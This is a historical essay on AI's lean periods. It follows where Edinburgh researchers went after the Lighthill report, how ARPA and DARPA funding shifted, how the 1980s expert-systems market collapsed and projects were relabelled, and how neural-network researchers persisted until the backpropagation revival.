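The younger researchers spread more widely. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, by Williams, Galanos and Yang, lists the members of two important teams. One, under Bernard Meltzer, worked on automated reasoning, or getting computers to prove theorems and draw logical conclusions. The other built Freddy, a robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to assemble wooden models from a heap of parts. The table shows what nine of them did next.

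| Researcher | Work at Edinburgh | Next move | Change in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Boyer | Automated reasoning | SRI in California, 1973 | Continued |
| J Strother Moore | Automated reasoning | Xerox's research centre in California, 1973, then SRI with Boyer | Continued |
| Robert Kowalski | Logic as a basis for programming | Imperial College London, 1975 | Continued |
| Patrick Hayes | Automated reasoning | University of Essex, by the mid-1970s | Continued, with more on everyday knowledge |
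| Harry Barrow | Freddy | SRI, by the mid-1970s | Continued in machine vision |
| Robin Popplestone | Freddy and programming languages | Stayed until the mid-1980s, then the University of Massachusetts | Continued in robotics |
| Rod Burstall | Freddy and programming languages | Edinburgh's computer science department, 1979 | Moved towards the theory of programming |
| Gordon Plotkin | Automated reasoning | Edinburgh's computer science department, 1979 | Moved towards the theory of programming |
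| Stephen Salter | Freddy | Engineering at Edinburgh | Changed field to wave power |

These researchers' destinations are easier to establish than their reasons for leaving. Moore finished his doctorate in 1973 and would have needed a job whatever Lighthill had written. He and Boyer were also Americans going home, to laboratories with better computers than Edinburgh's. Burstall and Plotkin waited six years, then joined a group that specialised in the theory they were already working on. Even without the report, a laboratory full of young researchers would have lost several of them during the 1970s. The report probably did more to make them difficult to replace than to make them leave.

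With Gregory, Longuet-Higgins and Michie, that makes twelve people, and all of them stayed in research. Salter made the biggest change of subject. But the evidence from Edinburgh is much better for its leading researchers than for everyone who worked there, because historians tend to follow people who became well known. Williams and colleagues also name Gregan Crawford and Ken Turner as members of the Freddy team, without saying what they did afterwards. Technicians and assistants on short contracts were more exposed to a funding cut than professors were, and some of them may well have left research.

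### From four academic staff to fifteen

By 1979 Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff, very few for what had been one of the world's leading centres. That number overstates the losses, because it excludes doctoral students as well as Michie, Burstall and Plotkin, who were still at Edinburgh but no longer belonged to the department. Still, Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade.

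The department survived partly by becoming more like an ordinary department. The old laboratory had taught only postgraduates, and the sociologist James Fleck found that other departments with heavy teaching loads resented its freedom. Howe's colleagues began an undergraduate course in 1974, added an introductory course in 1978 and launched a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. A university would have found it harder to close a department with undergraduates than one funded mainly by research grants.

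Edinburgh's researchers also produced work that later helped to bring the money back. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and logical rules and the computer searches for an answer. Prolog strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese programme to build advanced computers. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which funded joint research by companies and universities. Edinburgh's AI department used this money to grow from four academic staff to 15.

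At least 11 of the 15 were therefore new to the department's academic staff. Gregory, Longuet-Higgins, Boyer, Moore and Kowalski did not return. The department recovered by recruiting new people, and the money arrived about ten years after the report.

Opinion within the research council had changed before the Alvey programme began. In October 1982 Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill's conclusions, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill told the council that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by sidelining Michie. Peace within the department may have helped, and Howe can point to good research from the lean years. But a department with four academic staff is hard to call flourishing, and it expanded rapidly only after Alvey began.

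In the late 1970s British researchers began using a new label, "knowledge-based systems", for practical programs that combined AI methods with computer science and engineering. A council meeting in 1982 on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" led to the part of the Alvey programme that funded AI. Edinburgh started a master's degree in knowledge-based systems in 1983, and 40 to 50 students a year graduated from it. Howe also founded a non-profit institute, with about twenty technical staff, to help companies use the technology.

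This was only partly relabelling. The department kept "artificial intelligence" in its name until the university merged it into a larger school in 1998. Its staff also built up research on robots and human language, two of the areas Lighthill had criticised most. The new label seems to have helped attract companies and officials, and it described the applied work fairly well, but the department did not use it to hide its interest in AI.

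### Was there a winter outside Britain?

Haigh argues that AI had no general winter in the 1970s. He suspects that counts of students, researchers, conference visitors and publications would show the field steadily becoming an established profession. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, which circulated news and research summaries. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. By then one ACM member in eleven belonged to it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

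Over five years, the annual growth rate is

(3,500 ÷ 1,241)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.23, or 23%

Membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, which is about 19% a year, so growth sped up during the supposed winter. If 10% of members left each year, the number joining each year must have been about 33% of the membership. Over five years, about 3,200 people would have joined and almost 1,000 left.

A much higher exit rate would also fit the same totals. The table assumes that old and new members were equally likely to leave.

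| Assumed exit rate per year | Entry rate needed | Members from 1973 still there in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | About 960 of 1,241 |
| 10% | 33% | About 730 of 1,241 |
| 30% | 53% | About 210 of 1,241 |

Haigh's figures therefore show that membership did not shrink, but many members could still have left and been replaced. Comparing the names on the two membership lists would show whether the earlier members stayed.

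Membership is also weak evidence of employment, since a student or a curious programmer could join SIGART. A few years later, the *SIGART Bulletin* described American AI as a few highly visible laboratories, many smaller groups, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Membership could have risen in the smaller groups and other fields while the large laboratories cut jobs.

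Conference attendance is somewhat better evidence, because people usually need an employer or a grant to pay for their travel. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the programme, so the large laboratories still existed, whatever had happened to their budgets. Haigh also found that books mentioned "artificial intelligence" increasingly often throughout the 1970s. This is weaker evidence about jobs, because a book attacking AI counts as much as one praising it.

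He therefore makes a strong case that there was no general collapse of interest in AI, but a weaker one that the leading laboratories did not lose jobs. His case also has little bearing on Britain, where the Edinburgh staff count fell. Most of the world's AI researchers worked elsewhere, so an international total could easily rise while British departments shrank.

### What changed at ARPA

The leading American laboratories were vulnerable because so much of their money came from ARPA. In the 1960s its managers gave large contracts to researchers they knew, without formal competition or specified deliverables. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford.

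The Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent connection to a specific military function. Historians usually date it to 1969, when Congress attached it to the law authorising the following year's military spending. Congress softened the wording in 1970. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, but the earlier date fits better with the claim that Frank Rosenblatt lost his grants because of the amendment, since he died in 1971.

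The date affects how much of the American decline Lighthill's report could have caused. If the law changed in 1969, Congress began tightening military research funding almost two years before Flowers asked for the report. The report may still have given American officials another reason to doubt AI, but Haigh thinks it is unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory had much effect abroad.

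Under the new rules, ARPA managers had to give a more direct military justification for each project, and they attached more conditions to the money. A laboratory could lose its contract, or keep it by choosing a problem the armed forces cared about, such as understanding speech, so a researcher might change topic without changing employer. Haigh gives no annual totals for ARPA's AI spending, so the size of the cuts and the number of salaries they affected are uncertain. At least some American laboratories were still hiring. SRI, which had built Shakey with ARPA's money, recruited both Boyer and Barrow from Edinburgh.

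Haigh concedes that people at the most visible laboratories may have suffered. They feature prominently in the field's memoirs, which may explain why their bad decade is remembered as a winter for the whole field.

### Winograd's loss of belief

Lighthill gave some of his warmest praise to Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis on SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks. He reported that the thesis had made some researchers hopeful again about AI as a single subject. But SHRDLU needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending its methods to a much wider topic.

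Winograd also came to doubt that his methods would extend, but his reasons went further. He moved to Stanford in 1973 and worked with Daniel Bobrow of Xerox on a language for representing everyday knowledge in a computer. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister, argued that people understand language against a background of shared experience and practical concerns, and that nobody could turn all of this into explicit facts and rules. If so, a programmer could not make SHRDLU understand ordinary conversation just by adding more facts, even with a computer fast enough to search them.

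Winograd then concentrated on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The lack of money in the 1970s is a poor explanation for this change, because his book appeared during the commercial boom of the 1980s, when an AI researcher with his reputation could easily have found support. He remained a professor in the same department at Stanford.

McCarthy, also at Stanford, had written in his reply to Lighthill that nobody yet had a fully general way to represent knowledge in a computer. Winograd decided after years of work on this problem that it was the wrong one, but McCarthy treated it as the field's central unsolved problem and spent much of the rest of his career trying to solve it with formal logic.

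## What happened to AI workers when the expert-systems boom ended?

The commercial boom of the 1980s, which Winograd sat out, ended between about 1987 and the early 1990s. People who worked for companies suffered most. Start-ups that sold expert systems closed or moved into other kinds of software, and large companies shut down their AI groups or renamed them. In universities, the bust mainly reduced openings for students and postdocs. Most first-hand accounts come from company founders and people who held senior posts.

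### Who warned of an AI winter in 1984?

Governments helped to start the boom. In 1981 Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, and Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind DENDRAL, campaigned for an American response. DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 to build expert systems, computer vision and language understanding into military machines, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on the programme and had 92 projects under way at 60 institutions. Companies were by then spending over a billion dollars on AI, mostly on in-house departments.

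The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its "Dark Ages" panel at its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. Popular accounts disagree about who gave the warning, and some credit Marvin Minsky. The transcript that McDermott and colleagues published has six speakers: Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired; his colleague Roger Schank; Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed XCON. Minsky was not on the panel. His name appears in the transcript only because he and Waldrop had attended the same seminar that week. The journal's own citation for the transcript leaves out Ohlander, which probably added to the confusion.

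Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to work, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up would fail and nobody could get money for AI. In that case, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." This was a warning rather than a forecast, because he thought even a milder version was unlikely.

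Some of the panel were even less worried. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk". Ohlander expected several makers of AI computers and expert systems to fail, but thought government funding would last and probably grow. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would become better informed, and saw no reason for them to stop supporting research.

Schank was more worried, partly because large companies were opening AI groups faster than universities could train researchers, so the companies hired people who had often learned the subject from a book. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior defence officials.

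A man in the audience from one of America's fifty largest companies confirmed part of this. He said his group of four knew "very little" AI and was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". Some relabelling therefore began at the height of the boom, to keep managers' hopes modest. A mathematician in the audience remembered the glut of mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s and advised AI researchers that they could always call themselves computer scientists.

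### Why the market failed

An expert system goes out of date when the facts behind its rules change. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in XCON changed every year. In a system with 5,000 rules, the lower rate would mean changing 2,000 rules a year, or about eight every working day. A new rule can also conflict with old ones. According to Wright (1993), XCON's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current and consistent. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a figure Haigh takes from *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989).

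DEC could afford specialists to maintain its expert systems. It claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, or almost $700,000 for each person who maintained them. A company that saved $500,000 a year might have had to spend all of it on half a dozen specialists, whose wages were rising because they were scarce. When such a company gave up its expert system, it no longer needed the specialists.

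The early systems also needed expensive computers called LISP machines, whose processors were designed to run the LISP language. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcripts of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, Fritz Kunze recalled that these machines cost about $100,000 and that DARPA told defence contractors to buy them. His own company, Franz Inc., sold a version of LISP for ordinary computers. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs at least as well, and the LISP-machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year or so. Kunze remembered Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, going out of business in 1987, but it lasted until the early 1990s.

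Software prices fell just as steeply. Teknowledge, a company Feigenbaum had co-founded, was charging about $20,000 for a tool for building expert systems when a rival brought out a $99 program for personal computers. Another competitor, Neuron Data, charged perhaps $2,500. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that the early companies had suffered from "great hubris" about how hard their software was to copy. He also said that the chemical company DuPont bought the cheapest tools it could find and taught its chemists to write their own rules so that it wouldn't have to hire knowledge engineers. DuPont's use of expert systems grew without creating many jobs for AI specialists.

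Early sales had made demand look stronger than it was. Brad Allen of Inference, another seller of tools, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that his company was earning a million dollars a month soon after it shipped its product. Much of the money came from the federal government and from organisations trying out a new technology. After trying it, they decided it was too expensive or that they could build their own.

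In 1987 Jack Schwartz took charge of the DARPA office that funded AI, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI spending severely. At the end of that year the agency gave up its self-driving vehicle and turned its computing research towards machines for very large numerical calculations. Disappointing results were part of the reason, but Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that general budget cuts also contributed and that the programme's work on speech recognition had gone well.

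The pioneers still disagree about which problem mattered most. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, thought the tools were too complicated, because customers switched off the advanced features before trying them. Paul Harmon, who wrote an industry newsletter, thought too few companies had ever needed a large expert system. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take home, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

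Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp, another of Feigenbaum's companies, doubted that the failures needed a special explanation, since few start-ups of any kind survive for ten years under the same name. Burton Grad, who chaired the discussion, disagreed "violently". Many database companies had also disappeared, he said, but the database industry had become enormous. His objection seems right as far as workers are concerned. A programmer whose database company failed could join a competitor and do the same job, but when an expert-systems company failed in 1990, its competitors were probably cutting staff too.

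Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s, the worst case Drew McDermott had described in 1984 was happening just as he said. That is nearly true of DARPA but overstated for most of the rest.

| Worst case for about 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA cut AI spending sharply and dropped the vehicle in 1987, but some projects survived |
| Japan abandons the Fifth Generation | The project ran until 1992 and missed its main goals |
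| Every start-up fails | Many failed, but Neuron Data made a profit and sold shares to the public in 2000 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many company teams did, while universities went on teaching courses called AI |

### Peter Hart's career

Peter Hart, one of the SRI researchers who built the robot Shakey, lost his funding twice, nearly twenty years apart. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 2* (2018), he recalls that ARPA supplied perhaps 80 percent of the project's money and stopped funding it in 1972. ARPA also refused the team's next two proposals, first for an office assistant and then for a system to help technicians maintain fighter aircraft.

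Hart stayed at SRI and changed topic. He had already moved every couple of years between planning, search and computer vision. He said this was easier than it would be now because each branch of AI had so little published work that a newcomer could contribute quickly. In his memoir, *An Artificial Intelligence Odyssey* (2022), he describes turning towards practical applications once expert systems began to look promising in the mid-1970s. He made his name with PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geology, and by the late 1970s was directing SRI's AI centre.

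In 1980 Hart started an AI laboratory in California for Schlumberger, which provides technical services to oil companies. About two years later he and Richard Duda, another SRI veteran, left to found Syntelligence. Hart had left a research institute because of the boom, and he had been running a company for about eight years when the bust came.

Syntelligence sold programs that helped banks and insurers judge the risk of lending to or insuring medium-sized companies. A customer paid $1 million to $3 million for a licence and about 15 percent of that each year afterwards. By the late 1980s the company was profitable, with revenue of $10 million to $20 million a year and thousands of users in four countries. In January 1990 it had enough cash to last a year without sales. It made none for a year, and Hart closed it in early 1991.

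He blames the recession, and told the Computer History Museum meeting that the closure had nothing to do with AI winters or hype. His customers were in the industry the recession hit hardest, and a chief executive or chairman had to approve a purchase this large. But economists usually date that recession from July 1990, when Syntelligence had already gone about six months without a sale. Many banks were in trouble before then, so the timing may still fit his explanation.

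The recession explains what happened afterwards less well. Banks recovered, but Hart knew of no successor to his product. When Herb Schorr, who had worked on expert systems at IBM, asked why nobody had revived it, Hart said he had probably been "too tired to do it again" but that he didn't really know.

Many of Hart's technical staff kept their jobs for a while. Syntelligence's largest customer, a British insurer, bought what was left of the company and hired them to maintain the system, which ran for quite a few more years. They persisted, in the terms used earlier. But Hart also told a historian at the meeting that what the company had learned never got back to universities, so no new generation of graduate students picked it up, a loss that would not show up in a headcount.

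Hart did not think Syntelligence's failure had harmed his prospects. A prominent investor who had heard about it asked to be the first to see his next business idea. Hart contrasted this with Britain, where he had advised the government in the late 1970s and had come to believe that people never forgot a failed company. If he was right, an American founder could stay in the industry after a failure more easily than a British one.

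### Where other company staff went

Some start-ups survived by giving up AI. Inference moved into software for managing customer relations and later went public. Gary Hendrix of Symantec said that Gordon Eubanks, whom he had brought in to run the firm, "turned it into a completely different company". An employee could stay at either firm throughout the 1990s but stop working on AI.

Shrinking companies sometimes kept the people who were easiest to spare. Lenat, whose Cyc project was housed at the industrial consortium MCC, recalled that MCC had a ten-person purchasing department when it employed 450 people, and still had one when it was down to about 100 technical staff. Paying for all those administrators made every research project more expensive, and the most successful projects left to become separate companies. People on successful projects may therefore have left MCC sooner than others.

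These examples come from start-ups and a research consortium, but most of the jobs were probably elsewhere. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone who dealt closely with AI vendors in the 1980s recalls that the expert-systems business never became very large. Several of the pioneers' companies had revenue of only $10 million to $30 million a year. Large corporations spent far more on their own AI departments, whose staff have left far fewer accounts than the founders.

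Schank's complaint about those departments suggests what happened to their staff. Many had been programmers or engineers before being assigned to an AI group, and they could return to ordinary programming when the group closed. Few had been doing research, so few can have left it. The closure was a bigger loss for a researcher with a doctorate who had joined a company during the boom, because returning to a university meant competing for posts just as grants were shrinking.

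One practitioner recalls, in the preface to a book on intelligent systems published by Manning, starting out in the early 1980s believing that AI was "just around the corner". It proved much harder than expected, and in the early 1990s the practitioner took the same skills to other industries. This is a single account, and it is open to survivorship bias because the practitioner later wrote a book on the subject.

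### Professors, students and postdocs

Haigh's impression that established AI professors stayed where they were fits what universities were teaching. In 1991 the main American computing societies published a model curriculum that listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study. A department that followed it needed someone to teach AI, regardless of LISP machine sales. At the University of Manchester, where Haigh studied in the early 1990s, four AI lecturers worked alongside postdocs and funded doctoral students.

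Some prominent researchers did well. Nils Nilsson, formerly of SRI, was chairing Stanford's computer science department by 1990, according to that year's Schlumberger document *Artificial Intelligence*.

Researchers could stay employed in AI without continuing to work on expert systems. Judea Pearl of the University of California started out as an expert on search, but by the mid-1980s he was developing networks for reasoning with probabilities. By the mid-1990s the new standard textbook gave such methods special attention. Pearl made the change before the market collapsed, so he can't have done it to escape the bust. But once probability had become respectable, other professors could move into it without leaving AI.

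Schank moved further. *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) described a new institute at Northwestern University that was concentrating on educational software for businesses and schools. But he had told the panel in 1984 that he already had an educational software company, and that its programs contained no AI. The bust therefore did not start him in this direction, though it may have encouraged him to continue.

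The timing was worse for students. Schank said in 1984 that a doctorate in his laboratory used to take three or four years and now took five or six. A student who joined a similar laboratory in 1985, when companies were competing for anyone who knew some AI, would have finished in 1990 or 1991. By then grants were harder to get and companies were closing their AI groups. A professor in the same department might have noticed only that the next student was harder to fund.

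Haigh's strongest figures are for combined attendance at AI conferences. He reports in Communications of the ACM that it peaked in 1986, fell sharply, did not reach its lowest point until about 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. He gives no count of AI doctorates or job advertisements to support this part of his account.

Conference attendance is a poor substitute for a headcount because the conferences of the 1980s were partly trade shows. Harmon used the number of companies with stands at AAAI to gauge the market. If 3,000 of a conference's 5,000 attendees come from companies to buy or sell, and only 500 of those still come five years later, attendance halves even if every academic keeps coming.

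The length of the decline is more informative. Attendance reached its low point thirteen years after the peak, whereas it should have levelled off after a few years if the only cause had been salespeople leaving. This suggests that something slower also contributed. A long shortage of new students and postdocs would fit, as would a move to other meetings, since researchers who had once gone to two general AI conferences later spread themselves over about a dozen specialised ones. Separating these explanations would require lists of the people who attended.

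### How teams relabelled their work

Teams changed their labels to suit the people they had to persuade. Company teams had to persuade managers, who had once given money and respect to anything called AI but no longer did. Applicants for research grants had to persuade reviewers, and preferred terms such as "decision support". Start-ups had to persuade investors, some of whom were still wary of the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-2000s.

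People kept the old name where nobody objected to it. Syntelligence called its product an expert system when talking to banks and insurers, and did very well with them until 1990.

Suppose a bank's program has a rule that sends a company's loan application to a senior officer if the company owes more than three times its annual profit.

1. In 1986 a knowledge engineer gets the rule by interviewing the bank's best loan officer. The bank's AI group runs the program on a LISP machine and presents it as a copy of that officer's judgement.
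2. In 1989 the managers stop approving AI projects. The group rewrites the program in an ordinary language, so that it runs on the computers the bank already has and any of its programmers can maintain it.
3. The group now describes the rule as part of the bank's lending policy. Its selling point is that staff can change the policy without rewriting the rest of the program.
4. By 1995 the program is a "business rules" system. The rule about debts is the same, and the computer still applies it by checking whether its condition is true.

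This kind of relabelling changed what counted as success. An expert system had to match a specialist, which was difficult and invited embarrassing comparisons, whereas a business-rules system only had to apply the company's policy correctly and be easy to update. The new name was also more accurate in some cases. Chandrasekaran had estimated in 1984 that a useful system was about 10 percent AI and 90 percent other things.

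Neuron Data outlasted most of its competitors by sticking to simple problems. Alain Rappaport, a co-founder, said that it avoided complicated engineering and sold software that let people such as financial managers put rules into a computer quickly. Ted Senator, whose counts of paper titles appeared earlier, used the software to build a program that looked for money laundering in financial records for the US government. Rappaport called the rules "incredibly simple". The company that calculates FICO credit scores later bought Neuron Data's technology, and he thinks people there still use at least its basic principles.

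The harder methods did less well. The features that customers switched off in Inference's software included ways to track which conclusions depended on which assumptions. Programmers who spent the 1990s on business rules kept the if-then part of expert systems and had little reason to work on the rest. Researchers who had hoped to learn how experts think lost more, since writing a program to apply company policy didn't require studying that question.

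The field also lost credit for its successes. Rappaport pointed out that programmers now build rule-based systems without knowing that they would once have been called expert systems. When useful methods stop counting as AI, only the failures are still known by the old name, so the bust looks more complete than it was.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily just when DARPA was cutting its programme and American start-ups were closing. Haigh cites a 2018 article by Y. Shin on the "spring" of Korean AI research as evidence of this rise, and warns that English-language histories treat AI as almost entirely an Anglo-American story.

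South Korea's experience suggests that the technology's failings did not cause the winter by themselves. Korean researchers could read about the same expert systems and would have had the same trouble maintaining them, yet their funding grew. The most likely explanation is that their government was building up a young field and had not spent the early 1980s expecting self-driving military vehicles. The comparison is limited because funding can rise steadily from a low base and still pay for few jobs. The growth also did little for American researchers, who would have needed a Korean employer, and probably the language, to benefit from it.

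## How did some neural-network researchers carry on through the lean years?

Most of the researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s had salaries that did not depend on AI, because they held posts in psychology, physics, mathematics or engineering. Many lived in Europe or Japan, where ARPA's preference for symbolic AI mattered less. A second lean period, from the mid-1990s to about 2010, was milder. The best-known researchers who persisted through it, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, spent most of it in secure research posts, with students and a large conference of their own.

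### Outside AI in the 1970s

Olazaran Rodriguez names twelve researchers who worked on neural networks or related topics during the 1970s and adds that his list is incomplete. Five were in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, whereas the three main projects of the early 1960s had all been American. The table shows where eight of the twelve worked.

| Researcher | Post in the 1970s | Work |
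|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University from 1975 | Networks that sort inputs into categories without a trainer |
| James Anderson | Psychology at Brown University | Associative memory |
| Leon Cooper | Physics at Brown University | Learning in the brain's visual system |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Technical physics at Helsinki University of Technology | Associative memory |
| Christoph von der Malsburg | A Max Planck Institute in Göttingen | How nerve connections form orderly maps |
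| Shun-ichi Amari | Mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo | Mathematical theory of networks |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | Research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster | Networks for vision |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doctoral student in AI at Edinburgh | Vision by many cooperating units |

Olazaran Rodriguez treats the 1970s only briefly and does not trace these researchers' grants, so it is clearer who paid their salaries than who funded their research. A professor of physics or a broadcaster's engineer could at least keep a job without persuading an AI funder. Cooper was especially safe because he had already won a Nobel Prize for his work on superconductivity. Hinton was the most exposed of the eight, as a student in an AI department where symbolic methods dominated, but his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on memory models of this kind himself.

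These researchers also chose problems that did not require the missing method for training several layers. An associative memory stores many patterns in the same set of weights and can recall a whole pattern from part of it. In a simple version, the weight between two units rises whenever both are active, so the network learns without anyone specifying what a hidden unit should have done. Grossberg's networks and von der Malsburg's maps learned without a trainer. Widrow had avoided the same obstacle by giving up the study of neural networks and moving to antennas.

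Olazaran Rodriguez describes these researchers as retreating from AI into psychology and neuroscience, though it was hardly a retreat for someone like Grossberg, who wanted to understand the brain. A psychologist could publish a model of memory that ran on a few dozen units, because other psychologists would judge it by whether it made human-like mistakes, while an AI laboratory would have wanted it to do something useful. The work was also cheap, since it consisted largely of mathematics and small simulations.

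Some people with similar interests did leave. David Marr published influential network models of parts of the brain between 1969 and 1971, then moved to symbolic work on machine vision. He later wrote that explanations in terms of neurons had left out what the brain was computing.

### The cost of being scattered

Because they worked independently, the researchers who persisted lost touch with each other. In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, because, as Anderson recalled, people were "really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it." David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, remembered them as working "pretty much in isolation".

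Researchers in a scattered field can also overlook a solution. Paul Werbos described the essentials of backpropagation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone working on neural networks noticed. The field's few hundred researchers were spread over several disciplines, so he had no obvious place to announce it and no large group waiting to try it.

Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group in San Diego in 1981. Several members came from symbolic research on the mind. Rumelhart turned to networks because he had struggled to represent everyday knowledge in large symbolic structures. His colleague Donald Norman had argued for years that human thinking copes well with missing and mistaken information, but others called this hand-waving because nobody could build such a system. The revival therefore depended on recruits from symbolic research, then the dominant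 approach, as well as on researchers who had kept working on networks.

About once a year from 1981 to 1984, members of the group met with a few outsiders, including the computer scientist Jerome Feldman. Feldman called the participants "a small kind of revolutionary cell" and described the meetings as tough but supportive.

### How backpropagation trains a hidden unit

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method that the groups of the 1960s had lacked. Instead of needing a desired output for every unit, as LMS does, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each hidden unit would affect the final error. For each training example:

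1. The network computes its output, y, layer by layer. Every unit passes its weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sharp threshold.
2. The output unit gets an error signal, δ(output) = (d − y) × slope. As before, d is the desired output. The slope is the steepness of the curve at the unit's present sum.
3. Each hidden unit gets an error signal, δ(hidden) = slope × v × δ(output), where v is the weight from that hidden unit to the output unit. If the hidden unit feeds several output units, the program adds up their contributions.
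4. Every weight changes by η × δ × x, where η is the step size, δ belongs to the unit at the receiving end and x is the signal on the connection.

Suppose the output is too low and δ(output) is 0.1. A hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2, and the slope of its curve is 0.25. Its error signal is 0.25 × (−2) × 0.1 = −0.05. The signal is negative because this unit suppresses the output and should have been less active. With η at 0.1, the unit's weight on an input of 1 falls by 0.005.

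The method has no guarantee like the one for a single layer. With hidden units, the error is no longer shaped like a bowl, so training can get stuck at a low point that is not the lowest. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this seldom happened in their simulations. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that small examples could not show how the method would cope with large problems. Both sides cited a network that learned to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs was active. It needed 2,825 passes through the 16 possible input patterns, or 45,200 presentations. Minsky told Olazaran Rodriguez that in the 1960s "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials.

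Cheaper computing had therefore removed part of the obstacle. Each presentation to that little network takes roughly a hundred multiplications, so the whole experiment needs a few million. By the mid-1980s, a university department's computer could do that in minutes. Even a more ambitious program was feasible. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk to pronounce English. It read seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one. It had about 18,000 weights and took roughly 12 hours to train on a DEC computer. It reached 95 percent accuracy on the 1,024 words used in training and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker.

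DECtalk, a commercial product that used hand-written rules, still pronounced English better than NETtalk. Neural-network researchers were impressed that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop, while DECtalk had taken about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, replied that the part of DECtalk comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years.

### Who came back after 1986?

Attendance at neural-network meetings grew sharply within about a year. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants. Its successor at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986 had 160, and the organisers turned others away for lack of space. About 1,500 people attended a conference in San Diego in June 1987, and 2,200 went to the next one in 1988.

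Widrow went to Snowbird in 1986, about twenty years after his group moved to antennas. Nobody recognised him. When a speaker mentioned that something similar had been done by him in 1963, Widrow put up his hand and introduced himself, and then "everybody wanted to hear about the olden days". He decided to return to neural networks. By 1988 he was directing DARPA's study of the subject and was president of the new International Neural Network Society.

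Few others came back in this way. Olazaran Rodriguez counts Widrow among a handful of people who were active in both peaks, and most researchers in the second peak were new. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that the field grew from a few hundred people to several thousand during the 1980s. In their survey of about 700 neural-network researchers, 310 had entered the field in 1986 or 1987, and only a quarter had entered before 1984. About a third had a background in electrical engineering and a fifth in physical science.

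The speed of this growth is less certain than its direction. Olazaran Rodriguez reports an earlier count by Rappa and Debackere, in which the field grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, at a rate of 60 percent. If that is a yearly rate, the growth would have taken almost four years rather than two.

Most of the recruits arrived before DARPA's money. Widrow's study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months, for work due to begin in 1989. Some may have come hoping for funding, but the new method and how little it took to try it were probably enough to attract many.

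### A milder lean period

Neural networks fell out of fashion again after the mid-1990s, but this time they remained in practical use. At Bell Laboratories, LeCun, Bengio and others had trained networks to read handwritten digits, partly on examples from the US Postal Service. NCR put the system into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. LeCun later moved to New York University. Bengio worked in Montreal, Hinton mainly in Toronto and Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland.

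Neural networks seem to have been marginal mainly within computer science. The count by Cardon and colleagues puts connectionism ahead of symbolic AI from the mid-1990s, and it probably misses many papers by researchers who persisted, because its search terms include neither "pattern recognition" nor "machine learning".

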